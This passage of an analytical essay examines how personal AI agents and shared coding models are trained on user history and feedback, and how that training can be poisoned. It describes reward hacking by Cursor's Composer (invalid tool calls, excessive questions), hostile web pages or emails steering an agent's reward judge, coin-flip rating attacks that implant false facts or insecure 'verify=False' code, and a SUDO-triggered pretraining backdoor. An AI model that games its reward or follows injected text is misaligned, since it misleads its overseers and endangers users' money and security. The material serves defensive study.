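Lelle and Huo and colleagues assume that the attacker made the adapter. Such an attacker writes the training data, sets the number of training steps, and can keep adjusting the backdoor until it works. When a company trains an adapter on its user's history, the attacker controls none of this. He can only send emails or publish pages and hope the agent reads them.

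An attacker's success depends on how the company turns a user's history into training examples. If it trains only on answers that the user approved, a hostile email has no effect unless the agent first obeys it and the user fails to notice. If it instead has another model write questions and answers about everything in the history, the attack is much easier. A false email about the accountant's bank details then becomes a question about those details, with the attacker's account number as the answer. The attacker doesn't need to hide a trigger, because the user's ordinary request to pay the accountant is enough to bring up the false number.

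It is also unclear how much poison he would need. Twenty-five emails are easy to send, and if the user's training set is as small as Deng's, with about a dozen question-and-answer pairs, one bad pair would make up about 8% of it. Lelle's model had to learn a rule that contradicted hundreds of clean examples, while a false account number contradicts at most a few, so it might take less poison. However, the company may filter out messages from unknown senders. None of the adapter experiments described here poisoned a user's adapter through incoming messages, so the success rate is unknown.

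Such an attack would reach RPMem's memory especially quickly, since every session changes the memory within a fraction of a second. The main experiments did not include hostile sessions, but Zhao and colleagues' analysis of the gate suggests what effect one might have. The first session about a new subject changed the memory more than later additions did, and the ratio between the two grew from 1.31 after one update to 6.64 after 60, so an attacker who was first to mention a subject might have a lasting effect. The gate also weakened old information more when a new session covered the same subject, so a correction from the user could undo some of the damage.

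Unlike someone who downloads a stranger's adapter, the company has the training text and can screen it with the same checks of source and content that protect external memory. After training, the labels showing where the text came from are gone. A retrieved sentence can still be marked in the prompt as coming from an unknown sender, but training on an account number only makes the model more likely to produce it.

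### Deleting a user and deleting a fact

To remove everything an adapter has learned about a user, the company deletes the adapter file, any backups, any copy of the model with the adapter merged in, and the training conversations.

Removing one fact is harder, because no particular weight contains it. Han and colleagues write that forgetting in trained memory may require another edit or retraining, and ask whether a system can correct a memory without side effects. The dependable method is to discard the old adapter and train a new one from the untouched base model, using the history without the fact. With Deng's method that would take up to ten minutes for one user, which is practical for an occasional request. The company has to keep the rest of the user's text and find every example that mentions or implies the fact. If it misses a paraphrase, training will put the information back.

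RPMem makes this kind of retraining faster. It encodes each session independently, so the company can leave out the unwanted session and merge the others again. At 0.043 seconds per session, repeating 64 sessions would take less than three seconds. Waiting for an old session to fade would not remove it, because each update multiplies the session's share of the memory by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks it but never to zero. In tests on PERMA, accuracy on the relevant questions was 86.7% immediately after a session and still 86.5% after further sessions.

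Unlearning is meant to avoid starting over by adjusting the trained weights until the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. An experiment by Deng shows why this is difficult to do precisely. Setting the adapters to zero in the query matrices of layers 21 to 35 cut correct answers about known facts from 42.0% to 22.3%, but raised correct answers about absent facts from 40.3% to 73.3%. The same weights helped the model recall true facts and made it invent false ones, and zeroing them could not remove one memory alone.

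Further training may not remove much either. To compare with LoRA-Patch, Huo and colleagues applied three existing methods to the backdoored adapters. On Llama 3 8B, where the backdoors worked 76.8% of the time, fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at 78.4%. Pruning, which removes selected weights, left it at 80.2%, and a method that trains for consistency between layers lowered it only to 74.6%. These methods had to work without information about the trigger. A company that wants to erase a known phone number has an easier task, so these failures are stronger evidence about removing unknown poison than about unlearning known facts.

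It is hard to confirm that unlearning has worked. Suppose it lowers the probability of one digit in a phone number from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves the other digits almost certain. If another digit is now more probable, a model that always chooses the most probable token will give a wrong number and pass a test that asks for the number. But many assistants choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and would still give the right number about three times in ten. A tester would have to look at the probabilities and try many differently worded questions. Retraining without the number avoids this uncertainty, provided the company's records show that the number was in none of the new training examples.

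## Training a personal agent from its conversations

Deng's adapters learned from a fixed history. An agent in daily use also gets reactions to its work, for example when its user asks for a change or a command fails. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns these reactions into training signals and updates the model while people keep using it. They released the system in early 2026 for the personal agent OpenClaw.

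### From a reply to a weight update

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and sends its requests to a server that hosts the model. Suppose a user asks for an updated budget, and the agent writes new figures without opening the old spreadsheet. The user replies, "you should have checked the file first." The system handles the exchange in five steps:

1. Record. The server uses a session identifier to match the reply to the agent's previous action. It ignores side tasks, such as tidying the agent's memory files. The model still performs those, but does not train on them.
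2. Score. A judge, which is a language model on a separate server, reads the action and the reaction. It votes +1 if the reaction suggests success, −1 if the user wants something changed or redone, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. The system can ask several times and take the majority. Here the vote should be −1.
3. Hint. The judge also decides whether the reaction shows how the action should have been different. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Open the existing file before changing it." A reply of "thanks, looks good" would earn a +1 but produce no hint.
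4. Collect. The exchange joins a buffer of training samples, unless the vote was 0 and there was no hint.
5. Update. Once the buffer holds 16 samples, the system starts a training step and then sends the new weights to the server that answers users.

Serving, judging and training run in parallel, so the user never waits for an update. When the agent uses a tool, the tool's output takes the place of the user's reply. A passing software test counts as success and an error message as failure. Wang and colleagues write in a post about the project that every tool error serves as a reward signal.

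### A loss with two parts

The training minimises a loss for each token i of the agent's answer:

L(i) = w₁ · L_score(i) + w₂ · L_hint(i).

Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. The score part comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that normally compares several answers to the same prompt. A live user sees only one answer, so they use the judge's vote r directly. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote the answer, then

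L_score = max(−rρ, −r · clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28)),

where clip replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. With a vote of +1, the loss stops falling once the token has become 28% more probable. With −1, it stops once the token has become 20% less probable. This keeps a single update from changing the model too much.

The same vote applies to every token in the answer, although perhaps only a few of them caused the complaint. The hint part is more precise. The system adds the hint to the prompt and measures how this changes the probabilities along the original answer. It looks at the four tokens that the model found most probable at each position, and gives each token v an advantage of

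A(v) = w(v) · clip(log p_hint(v) − log p(v), −1, 1),

where w(v) is the token's share of the four tokens' combined probability. A(v) then replaces r in the formula for the score, and the four results are added together.

For example, suppose a user dislikes bold text. The model would open its answer with a bold marker with probability 0.6 without the hint and 0.3 with it, a difference of −0.69 in log probability. If the four tokens have a combined probability of 0.96, the marker's share is 0.625, and multiplying this share by the log difference gives an advantage of −0.43. The hint might also raise the probability of a plain opening word from 0.2 to 0.6. The log difference is then 1.10, which the system clips to 1, giving an advantage of 0.21. The update makes the bold marker less likely and the plain word more likely, so later prompts no longer need the hint.

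This kind of training becomes unstable if the hint pushes the model toward tokens it would almost never generate. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the system keeps the one that least changes the model's list of most probable tokens.

### Three simulated users

To test the system, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to simulate three users working through school arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset. OpenClaw ran on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which also served as the judge.

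- A student wanted homework answers that didn't look like the work of an AI, so without bold text, numbered lists or boxed results.
- A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading and rejected anything under 100 tokens.
- A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!"

Each session covered one task, and the user's first message never mentioned the preference. The agent succeeded when its first reply met the preference in three consecutive sessions. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions this took and averaged over five trials. They tested both a single model trained by all three users and a separate model for each user. For comparison, they also tested two external memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee.

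| Simulated user | Training, shared model | Mem0, shared model | Cognee, shared model | Training, separate models | Mem0, separate | Cognee, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Average | 10.3 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

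Training with votes alone took 14.1 sessions on average with a shared model and 21.1 with separate ones. Training with hints alone took almost 30 either way, probably because many reactions contain no usable correction. Combining votes and hints therefore helps. The choice of hint also matters. In a test with Qwen3-32B as the agent's model, the selected hints led to success after 12.5 sessions, randomly chosen hints after 16.1, and votes alone after 15.8.

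### Why sharing a model helped

With separate models, training was no faster on average than external memory, and for the student it was clearly slower, taking 19.2 sessions against Mem0's 13.4. In this test, training was about four sessions faster on average only when the users shared weights, which is a problem for He and colleagues' proposal to train separate parameters for each user.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the three goals are "inherently coupled", so progress on one helps with the others. A simpler possible explanation is that the shared model had more data and more frequent updates. The table appears to count each user's own sessions, which means the shared model had learned from about 31 sessions in total by the time it satisfied everyone, compared with about 15 for a separate model. Three users also fill the 16-sample buffer about three times as fast as one, so each user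 meets an updated model sooner. Wang and colleagues don't report a test that would separate the two explanations, such as giving a single user's model the same amount of data and the same number of updates between that user's sessions.

The three users were also easy to serve with one model, because the opening message shows whether the agent is solving homework, grading it or commenting on it, and the model can learn a different style for each task. If two teachers sent the same request but one wanted warm comments and the other wanted blunt ones, the agent could not choose the right style from the shared weights alone. It would need a note about each user in the prompt, or an adapter for each.

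In a second comparison, training on pooled data from many users again produced a large gain. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, had a model write notes on what each user seemed to prefer. In a flight recommendation task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted users' choices correctly 41.7% of the time from the raw history and 46.8% with the notes in its prompt. When they also trained the model to use such notes, accuracy rose to 76.0%. The data came from 624 users, and the method also worked for users who were not in the training data. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning how to recommend flights, while the facts about each person stayed in readable notes. An operator could train the model in that general skill on volunteers' data and leave everyone else's history out of the weights.

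### How far the comparison reaches

All three preferences in the OpenClaw-RL test fit into one sentence, such as "Don't use bold text, lists or boxed answers." A user could put that sentence into OpenClaw's instruction file and expect the agent to follow it in the next session. Mem0 and Cognee needed about 15 sessions, which suggests that they were slow to save the rule or that a 4-billion-parameter model often ignored it. Wang and colleagues did not test a handwritten instruction, the obvious alternative for preferences this simple. They also did not test habits that are hard to put into words, where training seems most promising.

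The measure of success is also crude. One comment written before training, "Correct. Well done!", already contains one of the phrases that mark a friendly comment. The test checks style, and the published comparison does not report whether the agent's answers or grades became less accurate. It is also somewhat unclear what the student wanted, because the main text describes a student hiding the use of AI, but the printed instructions for the simulated student call for step-by-step teaching and forbid asking the AI to hide its help.

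With five trials and no published spread, the gap between 15.0 and 15.1 is not meaningful, and the uncertainty around the 4.2-session gap is unknown. Results also shifted between versions of the experiment. The project's March instructions, preserved in a copy of its code (scitix's *OpenClaw-RL*, 2026), reported a clear improvement after 36 interactions for the student and 24 for the grader.

Models can also learn from real users' reactions, although the evidence so far concerns general quality. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models without a judge on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot sessions. Their method puts the user's next message into the prompt and measures how it changes the probability of each token the model had written. Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following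 instructions and improved slightly on all the other tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B also gained on the instruction test, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. For personalisation, however, Kleine Buening and colleagues also relied on simulated users.

The OpenClaw-RL test ended after 72 sessions at most, which is too short to show how well trained preferences last. *Route to Remember* (2026) compared retrieval with training the weights on a user's history. Training gave better recall of recent information for all eight users, but its recall gradually declined as the questions went further back, while retrieval hardly got worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which external memory beat weight updates and forgetting grew with the length of the interaction. A personal agent that trains for years would have to rehearse old lessons or keep them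 in text as well.

### The saving on prompts

Wang and colleagues argue that training is more sustainable because memory systems add text to every prompt, while their method only changes the weights. Memory systems do lengthen the prompt, but the paper gives no measurements, and for these preferences the saving is tiny. A 50-token style rule included in 200 calls a day adds 10,000 tokens. At $4 per million input tokens, that is 4 cents a day, or $14.60 a year, before any discount for caching.

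Training requires additional hardware and computation. The experiment used eight accelerators: four to train the model, two to serve it and two to run the judge. Every scored action requires at least one call to the judge, and corrections require extra passes through the model to measure the effect of each hint. Shorter prompts matter when an agent would otherwise add thousands of tokens of memory to each call, but the weights then have to hold far more than a preference for plain text. OpenClaw also continues to maintain its memory files during training, so its operator has to protect both the files and the weights.

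### How hostile text could reach the reward

Wang and colleagues did not evaluate the system's security. They acknowledge in their conclusion that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison the model, and that a personalised model may contain private information that attackers would want. They call for stronger filtering of the training data. The system already discards side tasks, unclear reactions and unhelpful hints to improve the training signal, but it doesn't check whether the source of the data can be trusted.

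A user's replies influence training most directly. Under its instructions, the judge treats any request for a change as negative feedback. If a user in a hurry tells the agent to stop asking before it sends emails, the judge should mark the request for confirmation as a failure, and may add a hint to skip it next time. Xu and colleagues saw OpenClaw write similar rules into its files, but here training would put the rule into the model's weights. If users share the model, this could also change how the agent treats people who want to confirm every email. Someone could give such feedback on purpose, and researchers have demonstrated poisoned feedback on other models.

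Outsiders may be able to influence the reward through tool output. The judge's instructions state that a successful, non-error result means the agent's action worked "and should be scored positively." Suppose a web page contains a hidden command to forward the user's invoices, and the agent obeys. If the mail program returns a success message, the judge should vote +1, which makes the agent more likely to repeat the action.

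The judge has little chance of noticing the problem. It has to decide whether the agent fulfilled the user's intent, but its prompt contains only the agent's output and the reaction to it, not the user's request. The tool's output also enters the judge's prompt in full, so a page could include text aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the user has approved the result. Taking several votes would not help much, because each vote depends on the same hostile text.

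A hint could carry more information than a vote, including false information from an attacker. Suppose the agent looks up an accountant's bank details and opens a page where an attacker has written that the number in the agent's last message was out of date. The judge might turn this into a hint containing the attacker's account number, and training would then make the agent more likely to produce that number. Wang and colleagues wrote stricter rules for agents that solve mathematics problems with tools, where hints may not repeat numbers or values that appear only in the tool's output. This rule is meant to stop the judge from giving away answers, but it would also block a false account number. The instructions for the personal agent don't include it.

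All of this is inferred from the published prompts, and some attacks would probably fail because a single poisoned exchange is one sample in 16 and clipping limits its effect. The system also favors hints that change the model's likely tokens least. But an agent may read the same page every day, and small changes add up over many updates. A subtle hint could also be selected more easily than a strange one.

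The closest experiments don't include training. *Trust No Tool* (2026) uses 1,753 tasks to measure whether an agent in use makes a harmful call when its tools behave normally until the agent's final call meets a hidden condition. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that most studies look at isolated components or particular routes of attack, and that risks over the agent's whole life cycle remain little explored. A direct test would be fairly simple to build. It would put hostile text into some tool results, run the OpenClaw-RL loop, and compare the judge's votes and the model's later actions with those from a clean run.

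The simplest defence would be to ignore tool output and learn only from the user, but that would discard useful information. When Wang and colleagues trained agents for other tasks, adding the judge's score for each step to the reward for the final result raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 on mathematics with tools and from 0.31 to 0.33 on operating a desktop computer. An operator could instead let a fixed program read only an exit code or a test result. The judge would then not see a page's wording, but the program would still reward the agent for sending an email it should never have sent.

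### The server and its keys

Everything an agent sends the model also passes through the training server, including the user's messages, file contents and tool results. The setup guide in scitix's copy describes the system as "self-hosted and private by design", since the model, judge and trainer can all run on the operator's own machines and no outside company has to receive the data. That protects a user who runs a server only for themselves, but if a company runs one for its staff, the operator can read everyone's conversations. Wang and colleagues' post also mentions training on Tinker, a cloud service, which would send the data off the operator's machines.

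An attacker who steals the server's access key might be able to train the model as well as use it. Each new request contains the reaction to the agent's previous action, and the server cannot independently check that a tool really returned that text. Someone with the key could therefore hold a conversation, invent the replies and tool results, and collect whatever votes they wanted. The guide tells users to copy the key into OpenClaw's settings file, where another program on the computer might read it. Its sample configuration also uses an unencrypted connection, so on an open network a third party could read the traffic or alter a reply on its way to the judge.

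Separating permission to chat from permission to manage training would reduce the damage. AReaL, another system that can train OpenClaw agents, uses a separate administrator key for management functions, according to its *Online RL Training* documentation. A separate key would not stop a user with an ordinary key from sending false feedback, so an operator would also need a key for each user and a record of whose samples went into each update. Without that record, the safe way to undo an attack on a shared model is to restore weights saved before the attack began, and every user loses what the agent has learned since.

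The keys on the user's computer may be worth more than the server's. OpenClaw has full access to the local system and connects to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe, according to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), which tested attacks on a live installation. A model that has learned to skip a confirmation can use all of that access. The OpenClaw-RL guide advises against sharing sensitive personal information with the model or including keys in prompts and logs. This advice is hard to follow when the agent reads its user's email, because any message may contain a password reset link or a medical result.

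## Retraining a shared model on user feedback

OpenClaw-RL updates an agent's model after 16 samples from one person or a small group. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, retrains its own coding model, Composer, on billions of tokens at a time from users whose settings allow it. All Composer users share one set of weights, so a mistake in how Cursor scores users' reactions affects all of them.

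### A new checkpoint every five hours

Companies mostly train coding models in simulated projects, where a program can run the model's code and score the result. In Cursor's 2026 report *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulation can copy the computer quite faithfully, but not the user. Another model can play the user, as in the OpenClaw-RL tests, but its errors then affect the training. Cursor instead trains on real editing sessions. It first used this method on Tab, its model for completing lines of code, and then on Composer.

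The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor's servers turn those responses into rewards. A training program uses the rewards to update all the model's weights and saves the result as a checkpoint. Cursor then runs the checkpoint through several test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

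Speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on answers from the same model that is being trained. Answers from an older version make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Users' reactions are also noisy. One user may delete good code because the plan has changed, while another may keep bad code without reading it. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to see any progress.

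Cursor tested Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Cursor reports that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. It does not give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that figure to 81.8%, and a gain of 2.28 percentage points would raise it to 82.3%.

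The first two measures are probably close to what Cursor rewards, so their improvement is good evidence that the training did what Cursor intended. It is weaker evidence that the code got better, because people also keep code whose faults they haven't noticed.

### Two faults in the reward

Composer twice learned to get higher rewards without doing better work. In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. If a task has a 30% chance of success, and success earns +1 and failure −1, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by an invalid call. Training therefore taught Composer to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

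In the second, subtler case, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead, because part of the reward depends on the edits it makes. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, asking too much was never penalized. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

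No attacker was involved in either case. Jackson and colleagues regard each such failure as a bug report. They argue that live training makes these failures easier to catch, because a model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, while users who need working code complain. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

The argument is sound for failures that users can see, but a program that skips a security check usually runs as well as one that performs it. The user is satisfied and keeps the edit, and training on that feedback makes the model more likely to give the next user the same flaw.

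### Whose data the companies may use

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on customers' data while Privacy Mode is on. If a user turns it off in the editor's settings, Cursor may store prompts, code from the project and actions in the editor, and train models on them. Even with Privacy Mode on, a model provider may keep a conversation that sets off an abuse detector for investigation. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current Privacy Mode wording to 10 June 2026.

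SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete (Cursor, 2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes concerns that arose while Cursor was developing Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal agent. The investigation shows that a user's setting protects data only if the company's internal systems enforce it, though it does not by itself establish that any data reached SpaceX.

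By default, OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT and Codex content, and this training improves ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Free, Plus and Pro users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls in the settings, as described in OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* The change affects only new conversations. Codex has a separate control for training on a user's full working environment. OpenAI does not train on data from its business plans or its API unless the organisation opts in.

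If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Someone who discusses a diagnosis for half an hour and then marks one reply as unhelpful may therefore have made the whole discussion available for training.

Anthropic switched to a similar default in 2025. It had previously trained only on the conversations of users who turned training on, but under the new terms users who don't want this must turn it off in their privacy settings (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, and does not use deleted conversations for future training. Anthropic's *Data policies* exclude Team, Enterprise and API customers from training unless they have agreed to supply data. According to ConductAtlas'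 *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, an outside reading of the terms, Anthropic may still train on conversations from consumers who opt out if they rate those conversations or Anthropic flags them for a safety review.

These settings protect the privacy of the people who use them, but they don't keep out an attacker, who will leave training on and rate as many answers as he can.

### How a rating makes a passing answer last

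Rating answers seems like a weak form of attack, because the user can only approve or reject what the model has written. He and colleagues (2024) warned of model pollution from harmful text in the chat history itself. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a user can do with ordinary prompts and ratings. The attacker has a normal account and cannot write the model's answers or access the training files.

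In the simplest version of the attack, a user tries to make the model treat an invented animal, the wag, as real. He asks it to flip a coin and reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that a wag is not a recognised species if it lands tails. He gives the first reply a thumbs up and the second a thumbs down. When the company later trains the model on its users' ratings, the model becomes more likely to produce the false claim.

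The coin matters because training can reward an answer only if the model sometimes gives it. Suppose that the model picks the false sentence with probability p, which depends on an internal score s through p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, rewarding the false sentence with +1 raises s in proportion to 1 − p, and punishing the true sentence with −1 raises s in proportion to p. The model gives the false sentence a share p of the time and the true one a share 1 − p, so the average push is

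p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The push is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02, or 25 times weaker, at p = 0.01. At p = 1 the model would have nothing left to learn. If the attacker simply asked what a wag is, the model would almost never give the false answer for him to reward.

The reply disappears when the conversation ends, but the change in the shared weights remains. For the attack to work, that change must also affect how the model answers an ordinary question, not just how it responds to a strange prompt about coins. Hillel and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the prompt that ends with the question "What is a Wag?", so that training would link the false answer to that question.

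Their main experiments used a training method called KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each answer it minimises

1 − σ(fβ(r − z)),

where f is +1 or −1 depending on the rating, r is the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its original probability, and σ is the function that turned s into p above. The number z measures how far the model has moved overall, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly r affects the loss. After a thumbs up, training lowers the loss by raising r, which makes the rated answer more probable.

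Models follow the coin instruction. GPT-5 gave the attacker's sentence 43% of the time over five trials of 30 samples, and Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 46.67% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, the small open model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its replies, sometimes with other text around it.

### What the false ratings changed

The usual training set of 2,000 examples combined 200 from the simulated attacker with 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for honest users. A script assembled the attacker's examples from prepared prompts, answers and ratings, so they are imitations of attack logs rather than records of a live attack. Training took less than an hour on one accelerator.

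Hillel and colleagues measured the attack's success with two tests. In the two-choice test, the model had to pick between a correct answer and the attacker's. In the open-ended test, it answered freely, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer showed signs of the poisoning. For code, they also checked directly for the insecure setting.

| Behaviour implanted in Zephyr | Attacker's option chosen, two-choice test | Effect on open-ended answers |
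|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, coin prompt only | 51% | None at this volume |
| Invented animals, coin prompt with question | 65% | None at this volume |
| False financial news | 80.7% | None at this volume |
| Insecure code | 53% | In 60% of answers |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animals 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time, so the shifts are large. However, a model that guessed at random would choose the attacker's option half the time. After the coin prompt alone, Zephyr no longer preferred the true option and had little preference for the false one.

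The open-ended results matter more for an agent, because users rarely offer it two prepared answers. When asked open-ended questions about invented animals and false news, the model went back to its original answers after training on up to 5,000 examples, even when as many as 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. When Hillel and colleagues attached the false answers directly to plain questions, which an ordinary user could not do, 200 examples produced them in 93% of open-ended answers. The model can evidently learn the falsehood, so the obstacle seems to be carrying it over from the coin prompt to a normal conversation.

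Insecure code got past this obstacle. The implanted habit was to write `verify=False` in Python programs that connect to a cryptocurrency exchange. This setting turns off the check that the program is connected to the real server, so someone on the same network could intercept or alter the traffic. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, false ratings can change an agent's habits more easily than its knowledge, for example by making it skip a confirmation or a security check.

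The training method also made a large difference. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, the attack showed up in only 11% of two-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. Both figures are far below the 65% that the same attack achieved with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

Diluting the false ratings helped little. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time in the two-choice test. Hillel and colleagues propose that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while honest ratings about other subjects hardly move it along that direction.

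If this is right, the amount of honest feedback on the subject an attacker targets matters more than the total. Suppose a company collects ten million honest sessions in a month, but only 20 of them involve one exchange's programming interface. An attacker with 200 sessions about that interface supplies 91% of the relevant feedback. The attacker would find it much harder to change how the model writes a loop, because millions of honest users would be training it to do the opposite.

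### 250 documents among billions of tokens

A much larger experiment also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the public web.

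The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, which had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got about 10 or 40. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The goal was to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

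Souly and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was already visibly damaged. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

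Smaller tests covered other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In tests, the Llama model behaved normally without the trigger, even when a similar phrase replaced it.

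### What carries over to feedback training

The pretraining result, the fine-tuning tests and the case of 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones all suggest that a company isn't safe just because an attacker contributes a tiny fraction of its data. But the figure of 250 is specific to the pretraining result and isn't an estimate of how many ratings it would take to corrupt a chatbot.

One reason is that the pretraining attacker writes the text the model learns to imitate, while someone giving ratings first has to get the model to produce the answer, and then hope that the effect spreads beyond his odd prompt. Another is that a rare trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so the model has no honest examples from which to learn the correct response. But an attacker who wants an agent to stop asking for confirmation has to compete with the ratings of every honest user who likes being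 asked. Anthropic notes that even in pretraining the result may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code.

Training on users' ratings is easier to attack in one respect, because anyone with an account can submit text that the company might train on. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has been getting their text into the training data at all, and that the exact number of documents needed has mattered less, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. An attacker with an account may still not know which conversations the company selects.

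There is much less evidence about commercial systems. Cursor reports that it retrains a shared model on live use and that unintended rewards have changed the model's behaviour, but it does not report any deliberate poisoning. OpenAI and Anthropic say in their terms what they may train on, but not how much weight they give a rating or how they screen for manipulation.

Neither experimental study fills this gap. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 and used it only to check that a strong model would follow the coin prompt. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test, and contacted major providers about the attack. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo test, the researchers supplied the whole training set themselves and changed only their own fine-tuned version, not the model behind ChatGPT.

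### Do large batches dilute an attack?

Large batches reduce random noise. If rating errors are independent, averaging 10,000 ratings reduces the typical error to a hundredth of its size in a single rating, and averaging a million reduces it to a thousandth. But if 1% of the ratings are coordinated to push the model the same way, their average push is 1% of a single rating's push in both batches, so it is larger relative to the noise in the larger batch. A larger batch weakens the attack only if the attacker cannot add accounts as fast as the company adds honest users.

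Batching may also slow an attacker down by limiting how many updates he can influence. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed to see more of them before the attack worked. They suspect that an attack needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If the same is true of feedback training, 200 false ratings in a single five-hour cycle would do less harm than 200 spread over several weeks. The slower attack would also look more like normal use.

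### What filters can catch

A filter can easily find prompts that begin with "Flip a coin", but Hillel and colleagues also used versions about random bits and games. In the open-ended test, a mixture of wordings worked slightly better than a single wording. An attacker could avoid a recognisable formula altogether, for example by asking for two versions of a script and then praising the insecure one. The objection to filters raised by He and colleagues applies here too, because each message may look harmless on its own.

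Looking for patterns across conversations is more promising. A company could flag a group of new accounts that rate answers on the same obscure subject in the same way, or limit how much any one account contributes. Suppose it accepts five sessions per account in each update and an attacker needs 200 sessions. The attacker needs either 40 accounts or one account and 40 updates, which at Cursor's pace take just over eight days. The limit therefore has to cover more than one update. The company also needs a record of who supplied which rating, which is itself private data.

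OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data. These measures may lower the risk of a leak, but they aren't meant to catch false feedback. A false rating about a Python setting, for example, contains no personal information to remove.

Filters can also distort what the model learns. Cursor filtered out invalid tool calls, and this taught Composer to produce them. A company that throws out every conversation with a security warning could similarly teach its model that the warnings carry no penalty, or remove the honest examples of how to respond to one. When the company discards a kind of example, it has to check whether the model is producing more of that kind.

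### Testing a checkpoint before release

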